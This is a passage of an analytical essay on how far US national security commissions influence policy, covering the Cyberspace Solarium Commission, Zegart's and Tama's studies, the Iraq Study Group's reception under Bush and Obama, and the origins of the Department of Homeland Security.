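Recommendations are more likely to be adopted when commission members keep promoting them after the report is released. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes a "full-court press with lots of media exposure". He admitted that his own commission hadn't made much of an effort.

The cybersecurity panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, did much more. Congress created it through the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2019, and it reported in March 2020. Its staff turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, which members of Congress could introduce without writing their own. Commissioners spoke at more than 80 events. Nine months after the report, Congress included 22 of the commission's provisions, by FDD's count, in the next defence bill, then passed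 the bill over the president's veto.

Within two years, Congress and the executive branch had wholly or partly implemented 58 percent of the commission's original recommendations. That is impressive for a congressional commission that had a broad subject and wasn't created in response to a particular crisis. But the figure includes partial implementation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 31 percent full-adoption rate in Tama's study. FDD also has an interest in the result, because it houses the project that continues the commission's work and tracks its recommendations.

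The commission had other advantages besides advocacy. The parties had no fixed positions on cybersecurity, and the annual defence bill was a reliable way to get its proposals into law. The pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying, and Montgomery recalled that legislators who needed material for the defence bill found the commission's drafts ready to use. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the commission's own lobbying added. Commissioners may also lobby harder when they think they can win, which would make advocacy look more effective than it is.

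The number of recommendations in a report seems to matter less than whether the commission highlights a few of them in its summary and public statements, because journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful. Dahl wondered whether commissions do better with a few simple proposals, and quoted what William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, told Tama about one unsuccessful panel: "We didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention." Tama replied in Holsti and colleagues that his data don't clearly show that shorter lists work better.

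A commission can publish a long list of recommendations without losing the public's attention, as long as it makes its priorities clear. The White House asked agencies for a plan on each of the Robb-Silberman Commission's 74 proposals. Tama's finding may also be partly due to his counting only the main proposals, which means that a commission's adoption rate doesn't fall if the government ignores dozens of minor ones.

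### Why Zegart found so little reform

The political scientist Amy Zegart reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about commissions on intelligence. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she tracked every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform from 1991 to 2001, a total of 340 from 12 studies. The government took no action on 268 of them, or 79 percent, and fully implemented only 35. An appendix explains how she catalogued them.

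In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, Zegart argues that policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and the need for reform but couldn't get the changes made. A Wilson Center summary of her work lists the main areas where the government didn't act: sharing information, setting priorities, recruiting spies and getting the agencies to work as one organisation. The September 11 attacks exposed these weaknesses, among others.

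Tama gives two reasons why his findings differ from Zegart's. She counted implementation, a stricter standard than adoption, and she studied a decade when most intelligence commissions were not prompted by a major crisis. The published figures give a rough idea of how much each reason matters.

| Group | Standard | Share of recommendations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence studies, 1991–2001 | Fully implemented | 10% | Zegart |
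| The same studies | Any action at all | 21% | Zegart |
| National security commissions without a crisis | Fully adopted | About 31% | FDD, citing Tama |
| Executive commissions after a crisis | Implemented, in FDD's wording | About half | FDD, citing Tama |

Counting any action as a success raises Zegart's rate from 10 to 21 percent, which is still well below Tama's rate for commissions without a crisis. That 11-point increase is smaller than the difference of about 19 points between Tama's commissions with and without a crisis. So Zegart's stricter standard probably explains less of the disagreement than the absence of a crisis does.

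This is only an approximation, because Zegart counted every recommendation while Tama concentrated on the main ones. Her 12 studies also included the FBI's own strategic plan and think tank reports, which didn't come from commissions as defined here. If officials accepted a recommendation but never acted on it, Zegart may have recorded no action where Tama would have recorded adoption. In that case, the choice of standard matters more than the table suggests.

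The two scholars disagree less about the 1990s than their conclusions imply. Tama also found that the Bremer Commission achieved little and that the Hart-Rudman Commission had little influence before September 2001. His more optimistic view comes largely from the commissions that followed disasters and scandals.

Both studies leave open whether the government should have accepted the advice. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a response to Zegart, disputes her assumption that the intelligence agencies needed reorganising after the Cold War. It also objects to her preference for centralisation and argues that the agencies gave accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat. If these criticisms are right, rejecting some of the 340 recommendations may have been sensible.

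### How reliable are the ratings?

Many of the people who rated a commission had served on it or worked for it, so they had a reason to exaggerate its influence. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the median would be too high, but Tama could still compare commissions. It would be more serious if members of famous commissions exaggerated more, because many of those commissions followed crises, and the ratings would then overstate how much a crisis increases a commission's influence.

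Johnson had other concerns about the ratings. Each commission received between two and 20, with a median of six. The Bremer Commission scored 3.08 although the government had adopted none of its main proposals, while Aspin-Brown scored only 2.78. Johnson thought Aspin-Brown had done more, but less visibly. It had helped to consolidate satellite surveillance, reduce staff numbers, improve communication between intelligence officers and policymakers, strengthen the director of central intelligence and get the total intelligence budget published.

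Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown as an assistant to its chairman, Les Aspin, so he had a similar reason to think well of it. The difference between the two scores is also too small to support a ranking. If interviewees gave whole numbers and Tama took a simple average, a score of 2.78 requires at least nine ratings and 3.08 at least 12. With nine and 12 ratings, if individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44, which is larger than the actual difference of 0.30.

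Hindsight may also have led some of Tama's interviewees to credit the Bremer Commission for its foresight rather than for its effect on policy. He conducted many of the interviews between 2007 and 2009, when it was clear that terrorism had been the right problem to study in 2000.

Tama replied to Johnson that the ratings can capture changes that outsiders don't see, because officials "surely took into account" a commission's influence behind the scenes. That is plausible for officials who dealt with the subject every day, but the problems of bias and small numbers remain. The ratings are more useful for separating very influential commissions from failures than for ranking those in the middle.

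The two-year limit on adoption also means that a short delay can determine whether a recommendation counts as adopted. Congress created the department that the Hart-Rudman Commission had proposed about 22 months after the commission's report. If Congress had taken three months longer, the commission's most important achievement would not have counted.

The small number of commissions also limits what the statistics can show. Classifying commissions by whether they followed a crisis, had an executive creator, had a narrow mandate and issued a unanimous report gives 16 combinations, so 51 commissions average about three per combination. Some combinations will have none, because favourable conditions often occur together. An executive commission appointed after a disaster, for example, is also likely to be fast, narrow and unanimous. Tama's regressions control for other variables, but with so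 few cases they can't estimate the separate effect of every condition precisely.

Later work has extended the data only slightly. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) covers commissions up to January 2009 and reports a response rate of 79 percent. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* uses this larger data set. Tama still relied on his research on about 50 commissions when he wrote about the January 6 attack in 2021. The data therefore can't show whether commissions have become more or less effective as American politics has become more polarised.

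### Did the commission or the crisis cause the reform?

A government under pressure after a disaster might change policy without a commission. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, giving the Justice Department and other agencies new counterterrorism powers. Tama counts it as one of three major counterterrorism laws Congress passed in the decade after the attacks, and credits commissions with prompting the other two.

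The statistical comparison includes only cases with a commission, so it can show that commissions do better after a crisis, but not how much reform the crisis would have produced alone. To find out, a researcher would need to compare disasters that led to commissions with similar disasters that didn't. Even then, the comparison could mislead if governments appoint commissions mainly after the worst disasters, or mainly when they want to avoid acting.

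Tama uses case studies rather than regressions to test the view that commissions rarely cause change. In his strongest cases, officials resisted a reform until a commission recommended it, as the FBI did with the creation of its national security branch. In his reply to Dahl, he cites research showing that disasters make reform possible but don't guarantee it, because someone still has to overcome the opposition.

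His evidence supports the claim that commissions have sometimes changed what governments did after a crisis, especially the form of the reforms. But some of the apparent advantage of crisis commissions must come from the crisis itself, and nobody has measured how much.

### Does this apply to domestic policy?

Tama thinks the same conditions should matter in domestic policy, but he doesn't test this statistically. He also gives a reason to expect lower success rates there. Changes to taxes or pensions affect almost everyone, so they provoke much stronger opposition than a reorganisation of the intelligence agencies, which barely affects most people's daily lives.

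Domestic commissions have a mixed record. An article in Good Authority credits panels under Theodore Roosevelt and Richard Nixon with influencing the creation of the Federal Reserve and the end of the military draft. But politicians dismissed the recommendations of Lyndon Johnson's commission on urban violence, and George W. Bush's commission on privatising Social Security won no Democratic support.

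President Obama's fiscal commission lacked several of the favourable conditions. Only 11 of its 18 members supported the final proposals, and there was no immediate crisis over the debt. The proposals won little support from either party in Congress, although 64 senators signed a letter asking the president to back similar measures. These examples are consistent with Tama's argument, but he chose them to illustrate it, so they can't provide a reliable adoption rate for domestic commissions or show how much difference a crisis makes to them.

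## What did the Iraq Study Group change?

The Iraq Study Group had many of the advantages that Tama associates with influence. Its members were prominent, most had retired from politics, and they wrote a unanimous report about a war that was going badly. President George W. Bush still rejected their main proposals. Five weeks after receiving the report in December 2006, he announced that he was sending more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq. In 2009 President Barack Obama set out to end the American combat mission under a plan much closer to the group's, but scholars disagree about how much the group influenced it.

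### How the group began

The idea for the group came from Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia who wanted people with "fresh eyes" to look at the war. In late 2005 he asked the United States Institute of Peace, a federal body that works on preventing and ending wars, to organise a bipartisan assessment, according to the sponsors' letter in an electronic edition of the group's report (Iraq Study Group, 2008). Three private research organisations also sponsored it. Wolf didn't think Congress could do the job itself, and told Tama that it was "dysfunctional, partisan, and polarized" and needed commissions to get past its divisions.

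Interested legislators consulted the sponsors and the administration, then chose James Baker and Lee Hamilton as chairmen. Baker had been secretary of state under Bush's father, and he accepted only after making sure that the president approved. Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, had been vice-chairman of the 9/11 Commission. Senator John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, hosted the launch on Capitol Hill on March 15, 2006, and congressional leaders of both parties attended.

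The group is hard to classify as either executive or congressional. Congress paid for it and the White House agreed to it, but no statute or presidential order set out its powers. It couldn't compel anyone to testify, and nobody was legally required to respond to its report.

Baker and Hamilton chose the other eight members, making five Republicans and five Democrats. The Republicans were Baker, former Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, former senator Alan Simpson, former attorney general Edwin Meese and former secretary of state Lawrence Eagleburger. The Democrats were Hamilton, former defence secretary William Perry, former senator Charles Robb, former White House chief of staff Leon Panetta and Vernon Jordan, a lawyer who had advised President Clinton. The members' average age was 74. Eagleburger replaced Robert Gates, a former CIA director who left in November when Bush nominated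 him as secretary of defence.

### How the members worked

The full group held nine sessions over nine months, including a trip to Baghdad at the end of August. It held none between September 19 and November 13, so the members did their final bargaining after the congressional elections of November 7, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Four working groups with 44 outside experts and a panel of five retired military officers supported the group.

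The Iraq Study Group consulted a very wide range of people, including Bush and his cabinet, the Iraqi prime minister Nouri al-Maliki, a representative of the militia leader Moqtada al-Sadr, and ambassadors from Iran and Syria. It also heard from General David Petraeus, who would later command the surge, and Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, who would help design a rival plan. Kagan's main partner in that plan, the retired general Jack Keane, sat on the group's military panel. So the members had access to the strongest advocates of sending more troops.

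The experts were less united than the members. One of them, writing for the Institute for the Future of the Book, recalled that Baker and Hamilton asked the experts at a final meeting for a show of hands on whether to try to stabilise Iraq or withdraw. Just under half voted to withdraw. The same expert complained that the members had never properly discussed some of the issues behind their recommendations with the experts.

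Another adviser, Wayne White, doubted that the Iraqi army could take over the fighting. In The American Prospect's *Advice Taken*, he said that the United States had tried to build a national army in Lebanon in the early 1980s, and that most of that army's units had gone back to their old sectarian loyalties. He recalled that some members of the group were shocked when he predicted the same for Iraq. The group still made the Iraqi army central to its plan.

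### What the members recommended

Baker and Hamilton presented the Iraq Study Group's report to Bush at the White House on December 6, 2006, then took it to senior legislators at the Capitol. It contained 79 recommendations, according to The Washington Times (2006). In the first sentence, the group called the situation in Iraq "grave and deteriorating", citing a rise in attacks from an average of 70 a day in January to 180 a day in October and the deaths of about 3,000 Iraqi civilians each month.

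The members rejected four alternatives: leaving quickly, continuing as before, sending many more troops for a long period, and dividing Iraq into three regions. Their own plan had four main parts.

The Iraq Study Group recommended that American forces gradually shift from leading the fighting to supporting the Iraqi army. The number of Americans embedded in Iraqi units could rise from 3,000–4,000 to 10,000–20,000. Commanders could find these troops by reducing the combat brigades, without increasing the total force.

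The Iraq Study Group wrote that by the first quarter of 2008, barring unexpected developments in security, "all combat brigades not necessary for force protection could be out of Iraq". Special operations forces, rapid-reaction teams, trainers and advisers would stay.

The Iraq Study Group proposed that the United States start a diplomatic offensive before the end of December 2006 and try to engage Iraq's neighbours Iran and Syria constructively. Iran's nuclear programme would be left to the separate talks among the permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. The United States would also make a new effort to settle the Arab-Israeli conflict.

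The Iraq Study Group recommended tying American support for Maliki's government to milestones on security, governing and reconciliation between Iraq's communities. If the government didn't make progress towards them, the United States would reduce its political, military or economic support.

The withdrawal goal was weaker than many people assumed. The word "could" made it as much a forecast as a proposal, and the goal appeared in the summary and main text but not among the numbered military recommendations. The nearest numbered recommendation was to finish training and equipping Iraqi forces by the first quarter of 2008, a date the members took from General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq. Baker later told the Senate that the group had "set no timetables". The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq Study Group* also noted on the day of publication that the report had no concrete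 timetable.

This vagueness probably helped the group's ten members agree. It also made the report less useful as a compromise between the two parties than its reception suggested, because their main dispute was whether to set a date for withdrawal.

### Why Bush chose a surge

Bush had begun to doubt his strategy before the Iraq Study Group reported. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said in PBS's *Stephen Hadley How Bush Started and Ended the Iraq War* that the president looked up from a morning intelligence report and said the strategy wasn't working. Hadley says the process that led to the surge began with that remark.

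By the autumn of 2006 several parts of the government were reviewing the war separately. Meghan O'Sullivan, Hadley's deputy for Iraq, led a review by the White House's national security staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assembled a group of officers to reconsider the strategy, and State Department officials wrote their own proposals. After the November elections Bush replaced Donald Rumsfeld as defence secretary and ordered J. D. Crouch, another of Hadley's deputies, to combine the reviews.

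Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from *The Last Card* (2019), a history built on interviews with the participants. SMU's *The Last Card in the Deck*, the website of the project behind the book, lists 28 interviewees, including Bush, Vice President Cheney, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, Wolf and the study group's executive director, Daniel Serwer. The first half of the book tells the story in the interviewees' words, and the second half contains assessments by scholars.

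The interviews are especially useful because officials kept the process secretive and compartmentalised at the time, as a reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXII 7* stresses. But most of the interviewees worked for the administration and were looking back on a decision that many of them considered a success. Casey and Rumsfeld, who had both resisted a large increase in troops, weren't interviewed. The book is therefore better evidence of how the surge's supporters reached their decision than of how strong the case against it looked in 2006.

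The rival plan from the American Enterprise Institute appeared a week after the study group's. Kagan and Keane proposed sending seven more Army brigades and Marine regiments, mostly to Baghdad, to protect Iraqi civilians and stay in the neighbourhoods they cleared. Keane met Bush at the White House on December 11, five days after Baker and Hamilton were there. On January 10, 2007, Bush announced he was sending five brigades to Baghdad and about 4,000 Marines to Anbar province in the west.

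The White House staff had already been working on a surge, but the institute's plan gave Bush a detailed proposal backed by a respected general when many of his own military advisers opposed sending more troops. Outside endorsement is one of the main things a commission can offer a president, and Bush got it from a think tank instead.

The two plans assumed different causes of the violence. The study group's members believed that Iraqis were fighting because their leaders hadn't reached a political settlement, so more American troops would suppress the violence only until the troops left. They quoted an American general who doubted that "all the troops in the world" could bring security without political progress. Supporters of the surge thought that the violence was largely what prevented a settlement. In their view, Iraqi politicians couldn't compromise while death squads were killing their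 supporters, so security in Baghdad had to come first. Baker and Hamilton could compromise on how many troops to keep in Iraq, but no compromise on troop numbers could satisfy a president who had come to think they were wrong about the cause of the violence.

Bush would almost certainly have changed his Iraq strategy without the group's report. Before it came out, he had lost Congress, dismissed Rumsfeld and ordered a formal review, and 66 percent of Americans already disapproved of the government's handling of the war, by the group's own figures. Tama argues in *The Power and Limitations of Commissions* that the report influenced public opinion about the war and put significant pressure on Bush to find a new strategy. It must have added some pressure, because a panel led by his father's closest political ally had told the country that his policy was failing, which made staying with that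 policy much harder to defend. The report may also have affected the timing of the change, and it gave his staff a well-known alternative that they had to answer.

### A sentence that helped the other side

The Iraq Study Group's members rejected an increase of 100,000 to 200,000 troops because the United States didn't have that many available for a sustained deployment, and because more troops might strengthen Iraqis' belief that the Americans were long-term occupiers. On the same page of the report, they said they could accept a "short-term redeployment or surge" to secure Baghdad or accelerate training if the American commander in Iraq thought it would work. That statement wasn't among the report's 79 recommendations or in its summary.

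The White House soon quoted the sentence in a defence of its new strategy, which argued that the Baker-Hamilton report supported its case and which the political blogger Steve Benen reproduced. On January 30, 2007, Baker and Hamilton testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the next day the White House released *The Rest of the Story* (2007), a collection of Baker's remarks from the hearing. Baker had told senators that the group's only two conditions for a surge were that it be short-term and that the commander want it, and he thought Bush had met both.

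The second condition was loose because the president chooses the commander. Casey, who held the post when the members wrote their report, had asked for a much smaller increase. Bush replaced him with Petraeus, who supported the surge. The first condition was loose too, since the members never defined "short-term". The last of the extra brigades left Iraq in July 2008, about 18 months after Bush's announcement and several months after the date by which the group had hoped most combat brigades could be gone.

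Baker's reading was still fair to the text. The increase was far smaller than the one the group had rejected, and the members had explicitly allowed for something like it. The White House treated the rest of the report much less fairly. The members had proposed a surge, at most, as a temporary step within a plan to hand over the fighting, but Bush was making it the centre of his strategy. The co-chairs disputed the administration's claim to have adopted most of their recommendations, according to news reports of the hearing that the White House release itself quoted.

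A sentence that made the report easier for some members to accept, or at least didn't prevent their agreement, ended up giving political cover to the policy Bush chose over the report's recommendations. The cover worked much as it had for Reagan and O'Neill on Social Security, except that Bush used it to avoid a compromise.

### What the administration did adopt

Bush accepted several of the group's lesser proposals. In his January speech, he credited the group when he announced that more American advisers would join Iraqi units. Baker testified that the president meant to double the number of embedded advisers. By the group's figures, that would have meant about 6,000 to 8,000 advisers, fewer than the 10,000 to 20,000 it had suggested. The administration also agreed with the group that Iraq's leaders should take measures such as sharing oil revenue and holding provincial elections.

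Bush moved slowly, and only partly, toward the group's proposals on Iran and Syria. In January 2007, he accused both countries of helping insurgents and promised to disrupt that support. In March, American officials met Iranian and Syrian diplomats at a conference in Baghdad. In May, Rice met Syria's foreign minister, and the American and Iranian ambassadors to Iraq held direct talks. In November, the administration hosted a conference on Arab-Israeli peace in Annapolis, Maryland. These meetings resembled what the group had proposed but were narrower and started well after its deadline of December 31, 2006. Rice and other diplomats had their own reasons for wanting the meetings, so the report probably made them easier to justify rather than causing them.

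If we counted adopted recommendations, as Zegart did for intelligence reform, these steps would considerably improve the group's score, but the score would be misleading. The members had called the diplomatic offensive and the new mission for American troops their most important recommendations. Bush adopted the first late and only in part, and for more than a year he did the opposite of the second.

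### What happened in Congress

The group proposed a middle course while the two sides were moving further apart. On the day of the report, Democrats offered to work with Bush if he was serious about changing course. But Tama's newspaper article from that month, *Why some national security panels have worked better than others*, noted that Representative John Murtha, a leading Democratic opponent of the war, had called the plan unacceptable because it would leave American troops in Iraq. Bush had already responded to leaks by saying that a gradual withdrawal had "no realism to it whatsoever".

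Brookings' article *Even the Wise Men Can't Save Us in Iraq*, published before the report, anticipated something like this. Everyone hoped the commission would provide cover for the option they already preferred, and it couldn't do that for all of them.

Members of Congress used the report in three ways in 2007. Democratic leaders took their withdrawal date from it. In the spring, Congress passed a war funding bill that required troops to start leaving Iraq and set a goal of withdrawing most of them by around the end of March 2008. The group had said only that this date might be possible if conditions allowed. Bush vetoed the bill on May 1, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

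Later that month Congress passed a second funding bill, without a withdrawal date, and Bush signed it. The law set 18 benchmarks for Iraq's government, required the president to report on them in July and September, and made some economic aid depend on progress. This was the closest Congress came to enacting one of the group's main ideas. But the law let Bush waive the restriction on aid, and it did not require him to reduce military support if Iraq failed. In September the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Iraq had met only three of the 18 benchmarks, but American support continued. Bush and Maliki had also been discussing benchmarks since 2006, and the study group had built on Maliki's list, so the group doesn't deserve all the credit for this law either.

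A third group of legislators tried to adopt the whole report. In June 2007 Senators Ken Salazar, a Democrat, and Lamar Alexander, a Republican, introduced a bill to make the recommendations official American policy. Wolf supported a matching bill in the House. The bills attracted sponsors from both parties, which almost no other Iraq legislation did that year, and the senators later offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither chamber voted on it. Democratic leaders wanted a binding withdrawal date, which the group had deliberately left out, and most Republicans wanted to wait for Petraeus's progress report in September. The House also voted in June to pay for the group to meet again, but the group never did.

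Salazar and Alexander were willing champions, but neither led his party or controlled the Senate's agenda. Their bill suggests that the report gave moderates in both parties a plan to unite around, but there were too few of them. Tama similarly concludes that commissions usually can't bridge the divide on prominent issues that deeply polarise the parties. By the end of 2007 violence in Iraq was falling, and Republicans had less reason to seek an alternative to the president's policy.

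### Did the group shape Obama's plan?

Tama's strongest claim for the group's influence, made in his reply in Holsti and colleagues, is that its report gave Barack Obama, then a senator, his plan for winding down the war. Senior officials from Obama's presidential campaign told Tama in interviews that they had intentionally based the plan on the report. Tama thinks a bipartisan report especially appeals to a candidate who needs to establish a reputation on national security.

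Hastedt disagrees, writing in his review that Tama "appears to overreach" by crediting the group when neither Congress nor Bush embraced its report and many people saw the surge as a repudiation of its central advice. He also objects that crediting the group departs from Tama's own argument about crises, because the war had divided the parties. And if a report can count as influential because someone took it up years later, he wonders how many other low-scoring commissions should be reassessed.

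The public record supports part of Tama's claim. On January 30, 2007, the same day Baker and Hamilton testified, Obama introduced a bill to remove all combat brigades from Iraq by March 31, 2008. He explicitly linked that date to the study group's target date. The bill would have let the withdrawal pause if Iraq's government met a set of benchmarks. This evidence is stronger than interviews conducted after Obama won the election, because it shows him using the report within eight weeks of its publication.

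The study group also had personal ties to Obama's campaign. Ben Rhodes, Hamilton's special assistant on the study group, became an Obama speechwriter. *Obama, Iraq, and Washington's unilateralist echo-chamber*, published by Just World News, quotes an article that placed him in the circle advising the candidate on Iraq. By June 2008 Hamilton was one of Obama's national security advisers, according to The Washington Times (2008). Republicans criticised Obama for relying on people who had opposed the surge and predicted its failure.

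But Obama didn't get the idea of withdrawing from the group. He had opposed the war before it began, and in a speech in Chicago on November 20, 2006, two weeks before the report, he called for a phased withdrawal starting within months. Other advisers also proposed a smaller force with limited duties. Colin Kahl, who coordinated the campaign's working group on Iraq, wrote a paper for a Washington think tank that recommended keeping 60,000 to 80,000 troops there through 2010, as The New York Sun's *Obama Adviser Calls for 60,000-80,000 U.S. Troops To Stay in Iraq* reported. The campaign denied that this was its position. At an event described in The Nation's *Obama Iraq Advisers Clash at CNAS*, Kahl listed the remaining force's tasks as counterterrorism, training, advising and protecting other troops. His list was nearly the same as the study group's, but another speaker thought it sounded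 very close to what the Bush administration was doing. By 2008, these ideas were too common to trace to one report from their content alone.

The table compares the group's plan with what each president announced.

| Issue | Study group, December 2006 | Bush, January 2007 | Obama, February 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat forces | Most brigades could leave by early 2008, if security allowed | More than 20,000 extra troops and no withdrawal date | Combat mission to end by August 31, 2010 |
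| Forces staying on | Trainers, advisers, special operations and rapid-reaction teams | Combat forces and more trainers | 35,000 to 50,000 for training, counterterrorism and protection, leaving by the end of 2011 |
| Iran and Syria | Constructive engagement | Pressure, with limited talks later in the year | Engagement with both |
| Iraq's government | Support to depend on milestones | Benchmarks without fixed penalties | Fixed dates for withdrawal |

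Obama's policy was clearly closer to the group's than Bush's had been, but it differed in an important way on whether troops would stay in Iraq. The study group expected a "considerable military presence" to remain in the region after the combat brigades left, including a significant force in Iraq. Obama promised to remove all US troops from Iraq by the end of 2011. That deadline came from an agreement Bush had negotiated with Maliki in 2008, as Holsti points out in his introduction to the same set of reviews. Obama's officials later tried to keep some troops in Iraq past the deadline, but failed because Iraq wouldn't give the troops legal immunity. Tama's claim that Obama carried out the plan he took from the study group therefore fits the change of mission in 2010 better than the full withdrawal in 2011.

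Obama took office on January 20, 2009, more than 25 months after the report, so nothing he did as president would count under Tama's two-year limit on adoption. That limit seems too strict here, because the next presidential election was always the most likely time for a change in Iraq policy. But waiving it means Tama is applying a more generous test to this commission than to the others. He had also been Hamilton's special assistant at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, which gave him good access and perhaps a reason to think well of Hamilton's work.

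On balance, Hastedt is right about Bush, and Tama is at least partly right about Obama. The report gave Obama, a first-term senator with little foreign policy experience, a respectable version of a position he already held. He could tell voters that Reagan's attorney general and the elder Bush's secretary of state had endorsed something similar. The report probably also influenced the details, such as the first target date and the tasks for the troops who stayed. There is no good reason to think Obama would have kept fighting in Iraq without it.

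### Did it help to present the report as a package?

The members insisted that their recommendations "should not be separated or carried out in isolation". The day after publication, Baker asked senators not to treat the report like a fruit salad and pick out the pieces they liked.

The members thought that milestones for Iraq's leaders, a plan to withdraw American troops and regional diplomacy might each fail without the others. They believed Iraq's leaders would keep postponing hard decisions as long as they could rely on American troops, so the milestones would put pressure on them only if the plan to leave was credible. Leaving was safer if Iraq's neighbours helped to keep the country together, which required diplomacy. Iran and Syria, however, had less reason to cooperate if they expected American forces to stay indefinitely.

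That reasoning applies to perhaps a dozen of the recommendations. It doesn't explain why a new policy towards Iran should depend on moving Iraq's border police from one ministry to another, or on changing how Congress budgets for the war. By describing all 79 as inseparable, the members made the claim easy to dismiss. They would have been more convincing if they had limited it to the change of mission, the diplomacy and the milestones.

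The Scowcroft Commission had also called its proposals inseparable, and its package held together long enough to pass because Reagan needed Democrats' votes to fund the MX. But Bush already had an army in Iraq and the authority to send more troops. To stop him, his opponents needed either a majority willing to cut off money for soldiers in the field or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and they had neither. As in the bargaining example with a president who prefers the status quo, an agreement between the other parties would not have been enough, and they hadn't reached one. Bush could accept the proposal on advisers and the sentence on a surge, leave the rest, and lose nothing by breaking up the package.

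Bundling the recommendations probably did some harm in Congress. Anyone who voted for the Salazar-Alexander bill had to accept talks with Iran, a withdrawal goal without a firm date and dozens of smaller measures, so each side could find something to oppose. The benchmarks were the one main idea that became law in 2007, and they passed after legislators had separated them from the others. Splitting up the rest might not have saved them, though, because legislators would still have disagreed over a withdrawal date.

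Obama also ignored the instruction. He adopted the group's new mission and its case for talking to Iran and Syria, and he turned the date by which it forecast that troops could leave into a commitment.

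## Why did the 9/11 Commission get its main proposals into law?

In December 2002, after jointly investigating the September 11 attacks, the House and Senate intelligence committees recommended creating a director of national intelligence to run the country's scattered intelligence agencies. That proposal did not become law, but in July 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended much the same thing, and President Bush signed a version of it into law less than five months later.

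Both panels studied the same attacks and proposed the same long-standing idea, so neither the crisis nor the idea explains why only one panel succeeded. The Hart-Rudman Commission had proposed a homeland security agency before the attacks, but nobody with enough power took up the idea until afterwards.

### Hart-Rudman: a plan that was ready before the crisis

Defense Secretary William Cohen chartered the Hart-Rudman Commission in 1998, and it reported in September 1999, April 2000 and January 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*. Its subject was very broad. Its members wanted to reorganise the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council as well as create the new agency, whose director would sit in the cabinet. Cohen had left office by the last report, so the commission had no patron, and no crisis had made its proposals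 urgent.

The press mostly missed the commission's warnings, with exceptions such as the Los Angeles Times' *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged*. Loch Johnson points out in his review of Tama's book that The New York Times published nothing about the warnings at the time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* quotes Richard Cohen, a Washington Post columnist, who admitted after the attacks that he knew a member of one of the government's terrorism commissions but had never got round to talking to him. In March 2001 Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill to create a homeland security agency, but it made no progress.

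Hart and Rudman were witnesses at a Senate hearing on September 21, ten days after the attacks (U.S. Senate, 2001). Another witness, Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, led a rival panel that wanted a strong coordinator in the White House. Bush at first chose something like Gilmore's plan, creating a White House Office of Homeland Security on October 8. Three days later, Senator Lieberman and a Republican colleague, Arlen Specter, introduced a bill for a full department, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lieberman said they had based the bill largely on the Hart-Rudman recommendation, in a statement published by the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee.

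For eight months, the White House relied on a coordinator instead of a department. In June 2002, after Lieberman's committee had approved a bill, Bush proposed his own plan for a department, while keeping the White House office. Frank Hoffman, who had worked for the Hart-Rudman commission, called the plan "an almost complete endorsement of Hart-Rudman" in Government Executive's *Homeland security reorganization reflects longstanding concerns* (2002). Bush sent Congress his bill on June 18 (Congressional Research Service, 2002) and signed the final law that November.

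A congressional aide told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without the Hart-Rudman commission. The aide had a good case, because Bush already had a different arrangement, backed by another panel, and changed course only after Congress had started work on a bill derived from Hart-Rudman. But the division of responsibility was an easy problem to see. By Lieberman's count, at least 40 federal agencies, bureaus and offices shared responsibility for domestic threats, and after 3,000 deaths somebody would probably have suggested merging some of them. The commission's influence is clearest in the form and speed of the change. Congress created a cabinet department within 14 months of the attacks. Without the commission, it might have spent those months arguing over what to build, or settled for a coordinator.

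Erik Dahl connects this case to research on "focusing events", disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem. Researchers have found that such events produce the most reform when a proposal is already in circulation. Dahl describes Hart-Rudman's proposed agency as sitting on a shelf, where policymakers could find it when they needed something to do. The historian Ernest May made a similar but less flattering point in 2002, writing that Washington "teems with solutions in search of problems". A government in a hurry adopts a plan that is already available, even though it may not fit the disaster.

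### Why the Joint Inquiry got nowhere

The 2002 investigation, known as the Joint Inquiry, wasn't a commission, because all its members were serving legislators. Philip Zelikow, who ran the staff of the later 9/11 Commission and so isn't a neutral judge, credits the inquiry in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) with first airing most of the intelligence failures. For example, American intelligence tracked future hijackers to Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and then lost their trail. But he writes that the inquiry concentrated on the intelligence agencies because only the intelligence committees took part. It also saw few documents about policy and couldn't examine al-Qaeda's side in much depth.

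Its first recommendation was a cabinet-level director of national intelligence. Some members attached harsh dissents, and Dahl writes that the proposals attracted little public support. At almost the same time, President Bush's intelligence advisory board privately gave him similar advice. Bush adopted only the board's smaller proposal, a centre for combining intelligence about terrorism, and put off the rest.

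Dahl uses the contrast with the 9/11 Commission to show the value of unanimity and public campaigning. The comparison is useful but gives the commission a little too much credit, because a lot had changed by July 2004. Inspectors had failed to find the weapons that American intelligence had expected in Iraq. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence and an influential opponent of splitting his job in two, had just retired, and a presidential election was coming in November.

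### How victims' families forced the creation of a commission

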